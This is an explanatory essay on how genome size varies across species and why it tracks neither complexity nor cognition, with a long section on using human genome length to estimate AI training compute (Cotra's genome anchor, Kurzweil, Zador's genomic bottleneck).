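# Genome size across species and what it shows about cognitive capacity

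## Genome size and how much it varies

Genome size, also called the C-value, is the amount of DNA in one unreplicated haploid set of an organism's chromosomes, the single set that an egg or sperm cell carries. Biologists measure it either by mass, in picograms (trillionths of a gram), or by length, in base pairs, the paired chemical units that join the two strands of DNA. Among eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, genome size varies more than 60,000-fold, and the variation does not match how complex the organisms are. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, the onion genome about 16 billion, and the South American lungfish genome 91 billion.

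The mismatch has puzzled biologists since the early 1950s. It also matters outside biology when people use the length of the human genome to estimate what it takes to build a mind. Ajeya Cotra did this in a 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive. Her "genome anchor" is the hypothesis that a transformative AI system would have about as many parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) as the human genome has bytes.

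### From base pairs to bytes

DNA has four letters: A, C, G and T. An A on one strand faces a T on the other, and a C faces a G, so whoever reads one strand knows both. Each base pair is therefore one of four possibilities, and picking out one of four takes two yes-or-no answers, or 2 bits. For the human genome, at 8 bits to the byte:

3 × 10⁹ base pairs × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits = 7.5 × 10⁸ bytes, or 750 megabytes.

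A billion base pairs (1 Gb) is equivalent to 250 megabytes of data, and a million (1 Mb) to 0.25 megabytes. One picogram of DNA contains about 978 Mb.

DNA holds at most two bits of information per base pair, and it reaches that maximum only if every letter is equally likely and independent of its neighbours. A stretch that repeats one short sequence five hundred times holds far less, because the sequence and the number of repeats describe it completely. So 750 megabytes is the size of the uncompressed file, which must contain less information than that.

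The word "haploid" also matters, because nuclei from the same organism can hold different amounts of DNA. A body cell in most animals has two sets of chromosomes (2C) and a cell about to divide has four (4C), so the same person could yield 3, 6 or 12 Gb depending on the nucleus measured. Some plant tissues have far more sets. *Genome Size of Life Forms of Araceae* reports nuclei of up to 24,576C in the seed's food store in *Arum maculatum*.

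Polyploids are species with more than two full sets of chromosomes. Gregory (2005) notes in *The C-value Enigma in Plants and Animals* that "genome size" and "C-value" mean the same thing in a diploid organism, but the egg or sperm of a recent polyploid carries more than one genome, and its C-value includes all of them.

### Measuring genomes, and a table of them

The largest known genome belongs to *Tmesipteris oblanceolata*, a fork fern from New Caledonia that, according to Science News' *The largest known genome belongs to a tiny fern*, grows to at most 15 centimetres. Fernández, Amice and colleagues (2024), in *A 160 Gbp fork fern genome shatters size record for eukaryotes*, measured it by flow cytometry. They stained cell nuclei with a fluorescent dye that binds to DNA, then compared the brightness with that of nuclei from a plant of known genome size. With an onion as the standard,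 they got 160.75 Gb. But an onion's genome is ten times smaller, and Hidalgo, Pellicer and colleagues (2017), in *Is There an Upper Limit to Genome Size?*, had advised keeping the two genomes within a factor of three, because the instrument's response may not stay linear over a wider gap. Fernández's team repeated the measurement with a fritillary of 50.47 Gb and got 160.45 ± 0.81 Gb, so the figure looks reliable.

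Figures for the giant animal genomes are less settled. In *Giant lungfish genome elucidates the conquest of land by vertebrates*, Meyer, Schloissnig and colleagues (2021) assembled 37 Gb of the Australian lungfish genome and estimated its full size at 43 Gb from the share of their raw sequence that matched the assembly. Earlier estimates for the species were 52 Gb by flow cytometry and 75 Gb by Feulgen photometry, an older staining method. For the South American lungfish, Feulgen staining also gave a higher figure than sequencing, with 121 Gb in Hidalgo's list against 91 Gb in the figures collected by Kimura, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) in *The inbred newt genome unveils molecular mechanisms of behavior, development, and regeneration*. The 130 Gb usually quoted for the marbled lungfish also comes from Feulgen staining, so it may well be too high.

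The mouse figure below comes from a second 2005 review, Gregory's *Synergy between sequence and size in large-scale genomics*, which gives the mouse genome as about 14 per cent smaller than the human one. The onion figure is the usual rough value, about five times the human genome. The last column applies the ceiling of 2 bits per base pair.

| Organism | Genome size (Gb) | Maximum storage | Source |
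|---|---|---|---|
| *Encephalitozoon intestinalis*, a single-celled parasite | 0.0026 | 0.65 MB | Fernández and colleagues |
| *Trichoplax adhaerens*, a tiny animal with four cell types | 0.04 | 10 MB | Gregory |
| Pufferfishes | 0.4 | 100 MB | Gregory |
| Mouse | 2.6 | 650 MB | Gregory |
| Human | 3 | 750 MB | Hidalgo and colleagues |
| Onion | 16 | 4 GB | Five times the human figure |
| Iberian ribbed newt | 20 | 5 GB | Kimura and colleagues |
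| Axolotl, a salamander | 32 | 8 GB | Kimura and colleagues |
| Australian lungfish | 37 (43 with unassembled DNA) | 9 to 11 GB | Meyer and colleagues |
| African lungfish, *Protopterus annectens* | 40 | 10 GB | Kimura and colleagues |
| South American lungfish | 91 | 23 GB | Kimura and colleagues |
| Marbled lungfish, also African | 130 | 32 GB | Hidalgo and colleagues |
| *Paris japonica*, a flowering plant | 149 | 37 GB | Fernández and colleagues |
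| *Tmesipteris oblanceolata*, a fork fern | 160 | 40 GB | Fernández and colleagues |

The range is about 61,000-fold. Seven years earlier, Hidalgo's team put it at 64,000-fold. The range has narrowed, even though the largest reliably measured genome is now bigger, because the estimate for the smallest, a parasite's, rose from 2.3 to 2.6 Mb.

The fern is probably an octoploid, with eight sets of chromosomes in its body cells and four in its reproductive cells. Its genome size counts all four of those sets, so each holds about 40 Gb, which is still thirteen times the human genome. The figure for *Paris japonica*, another octoploid, also counts four sets. The giant salamanders and lungfishes, however, have genomes that grew without any recent doubling of the whole set.

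Giant genomes are rare. Hidalgo and colleagues counted ten species above 100 Gb among the more than 15,000 with data. Most species in most groups have small genomes, and a few subgroups account for the very large ones. Genome size varies little within mammals, birds, reptiles and the main group of bony fishes, whereas salamander genomes are so large that, in the data Gregory compiled, the smallest exceeds the largest frog genome. Related species can still differ greatly. The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* has 0.18 Gb and the European brown grasshopper has 18 Gb, a hundredfold difference between two insects that are not generally considered far apart in development or behaviour.

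### The amoeba that held the record

Many textbooks and websites instead give the record to the amoeba *Polychaos dubium* (formerly *Amoeba dubia*), with 670 Gb. When botanists announced the *Paris japonica* genome in 2010, a blogger wondered in *Biggest Genome ever?* (Bioinfornetics, 2010) how *Science* magazine could have overlooked the amoeba, then found a reader's comment explaining why specialists would reject the 670 Gb figure.

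The estimate for *Amoeba dubia* goes back to one experiment. In 1968 Carl Friz (spelled Fritz in some later papers) extracted and weighed the DNA from a suspension of about five million amoebae, and got 0.7 nanograms per cell for this species. At 978 Mb per picogram, that is 685 Gb, the value Hidalgo's team cite, and the 670 Gb figure is presumably a variant of it. But Friz's result is the weight of all the DNA in the sample divided by the number of cells. Nobody had shown that this amount was one haploid set, or even that all the DNA came from the amoebae.

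Barzilay, Alcino and colleagues (2024), in *Re-evaluating evidence for giant genomes in amoebae*, list other sources of DNA that probably inflated the measurements. Amoebae are predators, and laboratories commonly fed them *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled organism with one nucleus that contains a great many copies of its genome. Large amoebae also harbour bacteria. Many amoebae repeatedly copy their whole genome in cycles, and those that have been fully sequenced carry many copies of a small extra chromosome. Later work on the related *Amoeba proteus* also suggests that the old estimates were too high. Friz had measured 300 picograms of DNA per cell, but in 1986 Byers measured isolated nuclei and found 34 to 43 picograms. An old count gave 500 or more chromosomes, but Berdieva and colleagues counted 27 pairs in 2019 using better methods. The fully sequenced members of the Amoebozoa, the broad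 group to which the amoeba belongs, have genomes of 14.4 to 52.37 Mb, at most a fiftieth the size of the human genome.

Barzilay's team also estimate the genome of *Amoeba proteus* itself at 24.5 to 28.1 Mb, but the evidence for this is much weaker. They fitted genome size to gene number across fifteen sequenced species, none from the subgroup that includes *Amoeba proteus*, and used the fit to estimate its genome size from its gene count. A giant genome is far larger than its gene count would predict, so this method would have missed one. Hidalgo's team still think the genomes in these lineages are large and that nobody has yet measured them properly. Either way, the 670 Gb figure is not a measurement of a genome, and the genome sizes of *Polychaos dubium* and *Amoeba proteus* will remain unknown until someone sequences them. *Chromatin diminution as a tool to study some biological problems*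 still repeats the old claim that some amoebae have 200 times as much nuclear DNA as humans.

### From constancy to paradox to enigma

In 1948 Boivin, Vendrely and Vendrely reported that the amount of DNA in a haploid nucleus is the same throughout an animal's body and throughout its species. Biologists did not yet agree on whether genes consisted of DNA or protein. The finding was good evidence for DNA, because hereditary material ought to stay the same from cell to cell and protein varies greatly. Hewson Swift tested this constancy in frogs, mice, grasshoppers and two plants, and in 1950 he introduced the term "C-value", with the C standing for "constant".

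Most reports of genome size varying within a species have not held up. In 1996 Price and Johnston reported that sunflowers changed their DNA content with the light they received, but four years later Price's group found that sunflowers in light make compounds that interfere with the dye used to measure DNA. Onions, which laboratories use as a measuring standard, have the same genome size on four continents.

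Surveys in the early 1950s found that more complicated organisms do not consistently have more DNA. This was unexpected because genes are made of DNA and a more complicated organism was thought to need more of them. In 1971 C. A. Thomas named the problem the "C-value paradox". DNA content is constant within a species, as it should be if genes are made of DNA, yet it bears no relation to the number of genes one would expect. David Comings was still complaining in 1972 that "the lowly liverwort has 18 times as much DNA as we".

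The discovery of non-coding DNA in the early 1970s explained why genome size does not track an organism's complexity. Most DNA in large genomes does not code for protein, so a genome can grow without gaining genes, mainly by accumulating repeated sequences. In humans, protein-coding sequence makes up less than 1.5 per cent of the genome.

Gregory proposed the term "C-value enigma" to cover several separate questions about non-coding DNA: where it comes from, how genomes gain and lose it, whether it affects the organism or has a function, and why some species have so much more of it than others. He argues that the word "paradox" invites a single answer, and that researchers kept offering one mechanism as "the" solution. The change has some substance, because someone can fully accept the solution to the paradox and still disagree about whether the extra DNA does anything.

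### Complexity and cognitive capacity

The old paradox depends on ranking organisms by complexity, which *The calculation of information and organismal complexity* describes as hard to define and harder to quantify. One rough measure is the number of cell types in a body, by which *Trichoplax*, with four, is the simplest animal. Discussions of genome size often move from this kind of complexity to intelligence. The Finch and Pea's *Having your cake and eating it* (2013) reproduces a passage saying that onions, amoebae and amphibians have more DNA than humans but "cannot possibly be more developmentally or cognitively complex", which combines separate claims about development and cognition.

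Cognitive capacity is what an animal can learn, remember and solve. An oak has many specialised tissues and no cognitive capacity in this sense. Two birds with similar tissues and body plans can differ widely in how well they solve problems.

The direct way to measure cognitive capacity is to test behaviour. An experimenter might teach an animal that food lies under the left-hand cup, switch the food to the right, and count the trials the animal takes to adjust, or hide food and test how long the animal remembers the place. These tests work fairly well for comparisons within a species, but comparisons between species can easily mislead, since a poor score may reflect weak eyesight, little appetite or a task that suits hands better than beaks.

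Hence the indirect measures. One is the number of neurons, which anatomists can estimate by breaking a brain down into a suspension of nuclei, staining those that come from neurons and counting a sample. Another is brain size relative to body size, since large animals have large brains whatever their abilities. A common version for mammals, the encephalisation quotient, divides the brain's actual mass by the mass expected for the body:

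EQ = brain mass / (0.12 × body mass^(2/3)), with both masses in grams.

A 65-kilogram person with a 1,350-gram brain has an encephalization quotient of about 7, on a scale set so that an average mammal scores 1. This quotient and neuron count are both indirect measures of cognition, and they can disagree because two brains of equal mass may hold very different numbers of neurons.

The onion counts heavily against the idea that more DNA makes a more complex organism, but it has no nervous system and so has no score on any of these scales. It therefore cannot test whether more DNA goes with more cognitive capacity among animals with brains. Nor can it refute the claim that a mind requires some minimum length of genome, because organisms without minds could also exceed that minimum. The same limits apply to the fern, *Paris japonica* and the amoeba, which are among the most striking cases in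 the literature. The axolotl and the lungfishes are more useful here because they have brains, and they have ten to forty times as much DNA as a human.

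## The case for genome length as a measure of what a mind requires

The best argument for using genome length is based on inheritance and needs no comparison between species. A human being begins with about 750 megabytes of DNA sequence from each parent, and the two copies are so alike that the second adds little information. The information that natural selection built up for making a human brain reached the embryo mostly as sequence, so it had to fit into that space. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) treat genome size as an "approximate upper bound" on what one generation transmits to the next. The bound is approximate because a child also inherits a working egg cell and, later, a culture.

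The bound also limits the space that evolution searched. Three billion letters allow 2 to the power of 6 billion different sequences, far fewer than the number of ways to wire a human brain, for which the exponent is in the quadrillions. Selection acted on short genomes that built large brains, and kept the genomes whose owners did well, rather than comparing wirings one by one. So a recipe for a mind exists that takes up no more than 750 megabytes, and engineers who could search among recipes instead of finished brains would have far fewer numbers to find.

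### Kurzweil's million lines of code

In 2010 the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used this reasoning to argue that the brain's design is simpler than many people supposed. He put the whole human genome at about 800 million bytes and estimated that, because much of it is repetitive, lossless compression would reduce it to about 50 million. He assigned half of that to the brain, giving 25 million bytes, or about a million lines of code. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski agreed that a million lines might be enough to simulate a brain. The biologist P. Z. Myers quoted the calculation in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* to attack it. Assigning half the genome to the brain seems the weakest step, since nobody can tell from the sequence which parts build the brain, and many genes work both there and elsewhere.

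Myers rejected the premise that the genome contains the design of the brain. He argued that a genome holds a set of molecular tools and some conditional logic for deploying them, and that the brain takes shape during development, through interactions among cells that depend on their surroundings and history. He gave the example of RHEB, a protein 184 amino acids long that plays a part in the brain. Kurzweil's scheme would compress its sequence to about 12 bytes. But to know what RHEB does, a biologist has to know how it interacts with three other proteins, which researchers learned by experiment because they could not tell from the sequence alone.

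Kurzweil replied that he had never offered the genome as a method for reverse-engineering the brain, only as one of several arguments against the idea that a comparable system would take trillions of lines of code. He added that brains are highly repetitive, with one module of four neuron types repeated about ten billion times in the cerebellum. Myers (2010) answered in a second post, *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, that measuring the information in a seed does not set an upper limit on the complexity of the process it starts. Similarly, he argued, counting the transistors in an Intel processor would not show that Microsoft Word is simple. He also said that the repeated neurons are not identical and that the genome does not specify the differences between them.

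Myers is right that a short seed can have a complicated result and that the sequence is of little use to someone who cannot model the cell. But the processor is a poor comparison for what a brain inherits, because Word contains information that programmers added after the chip was made. What a brain gains after conception comes from experience, chance and the ordinary chemistry of cells. Two neurons with the same genes grow differently shaped branches, but selection did not have to find each of those shapes. Chemistry is the same for every organism, so it does not need to be inherited. The limit on inherited information therefore still holds, but an engineer who wants a recipe as short as the genome must also supply something that does what the cell does.

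### The genomic bottleneck

Anthony Zador (2019) argues in *A critique of pure learning* that most animal behaviour is innate, which would explain why a colt walks within hours and a spider hunts from birth, while artificial neural networks needed millions of labelled examples. Related species of deer mice dig burrows of very different length and complexity, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. The wiring behind such behaviour must come from the genome, so Zador calculated whether a genome could hold a list of a brain's connections.

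For a small worm it does. *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses (the junctions between neurons). A yes-or-no entry for every possible pair of its neurons would take about 90,000 bits, as Shuvaev and colleagues work out, and the worm's genome can hold 200 million. For the human brain Zador assumed 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections. Naming the target of one connection means picking one neuron out of 10¹¹, which takes about 37 bits:

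10¹⁴ connections × log₂(10¹¹) bits ≈ 10¹⁴ × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.

The human genome holds at most 6 × 10⁹ bits, about 600,000 times too few to specify the brain's wiring even if every base pair were used for that alone. Zador puts the gap at at least six orders of magnitude, and *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) repeats that figure. His own round numbers give slightly less than six, and Shuvaev and colleagues estimate five to six for the cortex alone. On any of these figures, the genome cannot contain a wiring diagram and must contain rules for producing one. Such rules can be very short. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" wires a grid of any size, though a brain wired that way could do little. Under a more useful kind of rule, neurons connect according to the molecules on their surfaces.

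Zador called the mismatch the "genomic bottleneck" and suspected that it helps. A network with too many adjustable numbers tends to overfit, which means it fits the accidents of its examples, and rules that have to be short are more likely to be general. He noted that the marbled lungfish has more than 40 times as much DNA as a human (probably an overestimate), so the human genome could have been much longer, and its limited size may be "a feature rather than a bug". If the human genome could have grown and did not, we can infer from its length that 3 billion base pairs were enough, but not how many fewer would have been enough.

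Five years later his group (Shuvaev and colleagues) tested the idea on artificial networks. They trained a network with about 600,000 weights (the strengths of its connections) to recognise handwritten digits, which it did with about 98 per cent accuracy. They also trained a "genomic" network of about 2,000 weights to output the strength of the connection between any two neurons in the large network, given the neurons' labels. They trained the large network for a few steps, fitted the small network to the resulting weights, rebuilt the large network from the small one's output, and repeated the cycle.

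The rebuilt network scored 94 per cent before further training, at 322-fold compression. At 1,038-fold compression it still scored 79 per cent. When the team shuffled the generated weights, accuracy dropped to the 10 per cent expected from guessing, so the arrangement of the weights mattered as well as their distribution. On a harder task, sorting colour photographs into ten categories, a network rebuilt after 92-fold compression initially scored 76 per cent, compared with 89 per cent for a fully trained network.

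Transfer to new tasks was less consistent. Weights generated for digits did not help with pictures of clothing and slowed learning slightly. The photograph network's compressed early layers carried over to reading house numbers better than directly copied layers did. Compression gave that network a head start, but the network did not learn faster afterward.

The experiment shows that a small set of numbers can specify a much larger working network, and that ordinary training methods can find such a set. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) similarly reports that a small generating network found solutions as good as those from direct training and far more compressible. But Shuvaev's team compressed by factors of a hundred to a thousand, while the human case needs a factor of several hundred thousand. Their method also trains the full-sized network in every cycle,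 so it gives no reason to think that a system with a short description needs correspondingly little training, as the genome anchor assumes.

### The genome anchor

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. By "transformative" she meant a model whose widespread use would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody had trained one, so she took the human brain as proof that such a thing is possible and drew six estimates, the "biological anchors", from different facts about it. For four of the six, including the genome anchor, she used one formula:

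training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. The symbols mean the following.

- **F** is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second, which is the time it takes to process as much data as a human processes in one second. For a model that reads text, that is three or four words. Cotra centred F on 10¹⁶, ten times her central estimate for the brain, to allow for human designs being less efficient than evolved ones.
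- **H** is the effective horizon length, in subjective seconds per data point. It measures how much experience the model must go through before its trainers can tell whether a small change to it was an improvement. As the AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* points out, this was an early form of the "time horizons" that researchers now use to describe AI systems.
- **P** is the number of parameters.
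- **K** and **α** describe how the number of data points grows with P. Training takes K × P^α of them. If K and α are both 1, the model needs one data point per parameter. Cotra estimated both from existing machine-learning systems, with α a little below 1.

Cotra used the size of the human genome to set P, the number of parameters, at 7.5 × 10⁸, one for each byte. Nothing in biology makes a byte equal to a parameter, and a model that used two bytes per parameter would fit only half as many in the same space. She took the genome's size, 750 megabytes, from Wikipedia, thought it fairly certain, and said she had not looked into it further.

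She based H on the timescale of evolution. She hypothesised that the model must acquire some ability that natural selection optimised, such as learning new skills from few examples, and that it takes roughly a generation to tell whether a genome is good at this. She spread H evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between about 1 and 32 subjective years, with an average of about 5. According to a 2022 summary by the research organisation Epoch AI, there is only one genome anchor because evolution gets feedback on a genome so rarely that short horizons would make no sense.

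With K = α = 1 and H at 5 years, or 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, the formula gives

10¹⁶ × (1.6 × 10⁸) × (7.5 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10³³ FLOP.

The model would live through 750 million lives of five years each, or nearly 4 billion subjective years. Cotra's own median was about 3 × 10³³ FLOP, which works out at roughly two and a half data points per parameter, because she used ranges for K and α instead of setting them to 1. Epoch AI gives her median as about 10³³, but the difference hardly matters because she allowed three orders of magnitude of uncertainty on either side of the parameter count, from under a million parameters to 750 billion. If α is 1, that range alone spreads the answer from about 10³⁰ to 10³⁶ FLOP. The most expensive training run of 2019, for the game-playing system AlphaStar, took about 10²³ FLOP.

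These are Cotra's six hypotheses, with the weight she gave each.

| Hypothesis | What it takes from biology | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in a brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | The brain's computing speed | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | The brain's computing speed and the genome's length | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The brain's computing speed | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
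| Neural network, long horizon | The brain's computing speed | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10 per cent went to the possibility that all six were too low. Comparing the genome anchor with the long-horizon neural network hypothesis isolates the role of the genome, because both assume the same F and horizons that can run to years. But an ordinary network running at 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses, while the genome anchor assumes 7.5 × 10⁸. Because of this 400,000-fold reduction in parameters, the genome estimate requires about 30,000 times less computation.

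### Two readings, and Cotra's doubts

In a footnote, Cotra said that a more careful account would have to ask how human-designed architectures compare with the genome, and how much of the genome is relevant to building a brain. Kurzweil had tried to estimate the second quantity, and replacing her 750 million bytes with his 25 million would cut her estimate about thirtyfold if α is 1. That change is well within her error bars, but many biologists think that most of the human genome has no function, so the correction should lower the estimate.

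She also distinguished two things the hypothesis might be claiming. One is that researchers in 2020, given two to five years, could design an architecture that behaves like a genome, with under a billion parameters that expand into a model that uses as much computation as a brain. She was "quite skeptical" of this. Networks at the time performed between 1 and 100 operations per parameter at each step, and this one would need millions. Removing so many parameters means building in knowledge by hand, which moves away from machine learning towards ordinary programming, and researchers would have to know much more about how minds work. Small parameter counts would also have saved a lot of money, so if the trick were easy, someone would probably have used it already. Even with the right architecture, the usual training method, which improves a model by many small adjustments, might search such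 a compressed space badly and need far more data per parameter than the formula assumes.

This is close to Myers's complaint, put in engineering terms. A genome can be short because a cell interprets it, and the researchers would have to understand how the cell does this or invent an interpreter that works as well. Shuvaev's results slightly reduce the worry about search, since small adjustments did find working "genomes" for networks of around a million weights, but they don't reduce the worry about data.

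Cotra found the other reading more plausible. Here the model is an ordinary network with hundreds of trillions of parameters, trained mostly on short data points, such as predicting the next word. The genome is used only to estimate how many long data points the model also needs. Evolution optimised abilities that take years to appear, and the result fits in a 750-megabyte genome, so perhaps that is all there is to learn over horizons of years. At one data point per parameter, about one in 400,000 would have to be long. These would still account for most of the computation as long as the short ones averaged less than about seven minutes, so this reading gives roughly the same total as the first.

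She remained "somewhat skeptical" even of this. If learning to learn took so little compute, she argued, partly from a calculation using the mouse genome, AI systems should have shown more of it by 2020. She also saw no strong reason to prefer the genome to other ways of guessing the share of long data points. She based the 10 per cent weight mostly on this second reading.

Horizon length may be the weaker input anyway. A later Epoch investigation, *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, tentatively concluded that horizon length is not usable in practice for estimating the compute needed to train transformative AI. It is hard to measure, and the formula leaves out techniques that reduce the compute needed, such as curriculum learning, which trains a model on easier tasks first. The genome at least has a definite parameter count, even if the meaning of that count is uncertain, but horizon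 length has to be chosen by judgement, and it contributes a factor of more than 10⁸ to the genome anchor.

### How the forecast turned out

Cotra combined the six hypotheses with projections of algorithmic progress, hardware prices and spending, and got a median date of 2050 for transformative AI. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), two later forecasting models used the same method to estimate the computation required, and added the effect of AI speeding up AI research. In 2022, Cotra moved her median date to 2040.

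Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in February 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and judged the headline date about twenty years too late. He thought much of the rest had held up. Progress had come largely from more computation, as Cotra expected, and her projections of spending and hardware prices were close. The main error was in algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. She had assumed about 30 per cent a year, relying mainly on a study of how much less computation newer image-recognition systems needed to match AlexNet, a system from 2012. Progress at the frontier, a harder problem with more room for improvement, was about 200 per cent a year. Combined with growth in spending and hardware, this increased effective computation 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. When another analyst,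 John Crox, put the observed rates into one of the successor models, its date for human-level AI moved to 2030.

The choice among anchors mattered little by comparison. Alexander reports on Astral Codex Ten that keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result because the extreme anchors roughly cancel out, though he allows that this might be good luck. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had rejected the anchors altogether, and his expected date, well before 2050, now looks better than Cotra's. But Cotra's date was wrong for reasons that had little to do with the genome, so the forecast's record is little evidence for or against the genome anchor.

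By a rough calculation, using the medium-horizon median instead of the genome anchor's median, which is ten times lower, delays the projected date by only one or two years. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. If effective computation grew 3.6-fold every year from there, it would reach the genome anchor's median in about 2039 and the medium-horizon median in about 2041. At 10.7-fold a year, the dates would be about 2030 and 2031.

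## The case that most of the variation is DNA without a function

Gregory, Alexander Palazzo, Ford Doolittle and many other biologists think that most of the DNA counted in the genome anchor does nothing for the person who carries it, and that the same is true of nearly all the extra DNA that lungfish and onions have compared with humans. Such DNA is usually called "junk DNA". The term does not cover all non-coding DNA, since some non-coding sequences switch genes on and off. If these biologists are right, genome size varies mainly because some lineages gain DNA faster than they lose it, regardless of what the organism needs.

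### How genomes grow and shrink

Most of the growth comes from transposable elements, sequences that can copy or move themselves within a genome. The most important here are retrotransposons, which the cell copies into RNA. Enzymes turn the RNA back into DNA and insert it somewhere else in the genome. The original stays in place, so every round adds a copy. One short human element, Alu, has more than a million copies, according to Gregory's *junk dna and the onion test* in Science 2.0. At about 300 base pairs each, they take up about 0.3 Gb, a tenth of the genome. According to *Satellite DNA*, transposable elements of all kinds make up 45 per cent of the human genome, 52 per cent of the opossum's and 85 per cent of maize's.

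Differences in gene number explain little of the variation in genome size. *Selfish genetic elements* compares thale cress, a small weed used as a model plant in laboratories, with the Norway spruce. Both have around 30,000 genes, but the spruce genome is about 100 times larger because transposable elements have accumulated in it.

The broadest test among animals is *Effective population size does not explain long-term variation in genome size* (Marino, Debaecker and colleagues, 2025), which covered 807 species of birds, mammals, ray-finned fishes, insects and molluscs and measured transposable elements in 672 of them. The amount of transposable-element DNA accounted for 75 per cent of the variation in genome size, or 42 per cent after correcting for the resemblance between related species. Some of this relationship is expected because the elements are part of the genome, but duplicated genes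 are too, and they accounted for only 2 per cent. Birds are the exception. Their genomes are all similar in size, and the elements explain little of the variation that remains.

Introns grow in the same way. An intron is a stretch inside a gene that the cell copies into RNA and then cuts out before making the protein. A transposable element usually does less damage in an intron than in the coding sequence, so introns can lengthen over millions of years while the protein stays the same.

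Polyploidy enlarges a genome in one step. It is a major source of variation in genome size in plants and a smaller one in animals. *Small, but surprisingly repetitive genomes* describes a genus of carnivorous plants whose genomes vary up to 25-fold in size, with the larger changes caused by polyploidy. Among animals, only 24 of Marino's species had duplicates of more than 30 per cent of a standard set of genes, and 13 of those were sturgeons, salmon, carp and their relatives, whose ancestors are known to have doubled their genomes.

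Genomes also lose DNA. Errors in copying or repair often delete a few base pairs, and these deletions gradually remove any sequence that selection does not protect. Recombination, the exchange of matching stretches between chromosomes, causes larger losses. Two nearly identical repeats can line up by mistake, and the exchange then cuts out the DNA between them.

A genome can become enormous through slow loss of DNA as well as fast copying, and salamanders seem to have had both. In *Hellbender Genome Sequences Shed Light on Genomic Expansion*, Sun and Mueller (2014) sampled the 55 Gb genome of the hellbender, a large North American salamander. They compared 31,920 copies of transposable elements with reconstructions of their ancestors and counted the base pairs lost per single-letter change, using the letter changes as a clock. The hellbender, like the four other salamanders they examined,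 lost DNA more slowly than vertebrates with ordinary-sized genomes. The method counts only gaps of up to 30 base pairs, so it does not show whether salamanders are also slow to lose DNA through recombination.

### Two giant genomes

The Australian lungfish has about 14 times as much DNA as a human. Meyer and colleagues found about 31,000 genes in its genome, which is ordinary for a vertebrate, and its chromosomes still correspond to those of other vertebrates. One matches a chromosome of the spotted gar, a fish, along its whole length but is more than thirty times as long. The genes stayed in place while DNA accumulated between and inside them.

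Most of the added DNA consists of repeats. Meyer's team first identified 67 per cent of the assembled genome as repetitive. They then hid that part and searched the rest again, finding another 24 per cent, for a total of about 90 per cent. They estimate that early lungfishes gained a little over 160 Mb per million years between about 400 and 200 million years ago, and that the Australian lineage has gained about 39 Mb per million years since. Two hundred million years at each rate adds roughly 32 + 8 = 40 Gb, nearly all of the present 43 Gb. The later rate is a net gain of 39 base pairs a year, which one new element of about 4,000 base pairs per century would supply.

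The average lungfish intron is 50,000 base pairs long, compared with 6,000 in humans and 1,000 in a pufferfish. But introns take up 21 per cent of the genome in both lungfish and humans, as expected if transposable elements accumulate inside genes about as readily as between them. Introns are shorter in the genes that control development, so selection may limit their growth there.

Smith, Putta and colleagues (2009) found the same pattern in the axolotl. In *Genic regions of a large salamander genome contain long introns*, they sequenced sixteen pieces of its 32 Gb genome. In five genes that they could match securely with human ones, the coding sequences were about as long as the human versions, but the introns averaged 9,454 base pairs, against 1,938 in humans. Meyer's team give a much higher axolotl average, about 50,000 base pairs. The 2009 sample probably missed the longest introns because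 its cloned pieces were only about 110,000 base pairs long.

Smith's team suspected that some of this extra sequence was useful. In the introns they predicted 70 microRNAs (short RNAs that regulate genes) and 21 small RNAs of another kind, a higher density than in the matching human introns. But together these filled less than 3 per cent of the intron sequence, and only two of the 70 matched small RNAs from regenerating axolotl limbs. The introns also seemed to contain few repeats. That result is weak because the sample covered about one part in 19,000 of the genome, so a repeat family with 10,000 copies might appear in it once or not at all. The later assembly of the axolotl genome is 65.6 per cent repetitive (Carducci, Carotti and colleagues, 2021, *Investigation of the activity of transposable elements*).

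### Selfish DNA

In 1980 Leslie Orgel and Francis Crick, and separately W. Ford Doolittle and Carmen Sapienza, argued that DNA without a function can persist despite selection because a sequence can spread simply by copying itself. They called it "selfish DNA".

A transposable element can spread without benefiting the organism that carries it. Suppose one parent carries a single copy. Half the offspring inherit it. If the element adds a second copy on another chromosome in that parent's reproductive cells, three quarters of the offspring inherit at least one. A couple with two surviving children then leaves an average of 1.5 carriers instead of 1, so the element spreads unless it reduces its carriers' surviving offspring by more than a third. Real elements copy themselves far less often than once a generation, so they can spread only if they do far less harm. Gregory compares transposable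 elements to viruses, whose existence nobody explains by a benefit to the host.

Biologists quickly accepted this as an explanation of why transposable elements exist. It does less to explain why a lungfish has so many more of them than a pufferfish. Cells use proteins and small RNAs to shut the elements down, and differences in these defences may explain part of the difference. For example, a burrowing frog with an unusually small genome has few transposable elements, and its genes for one such defence are especially active. Weak defences alone do not explain the largest genomes, however. Carducci's team found that in a newt with about twelve times as much DNA as a human, both the silencing genes and the transposable elements were highly active. In an African lungfish with a genome of similar size, the elements were much less active. Other researchers have called that genome a "cemetery"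 of transposable elements, where copies from an ancient burst have been decaying ever since.

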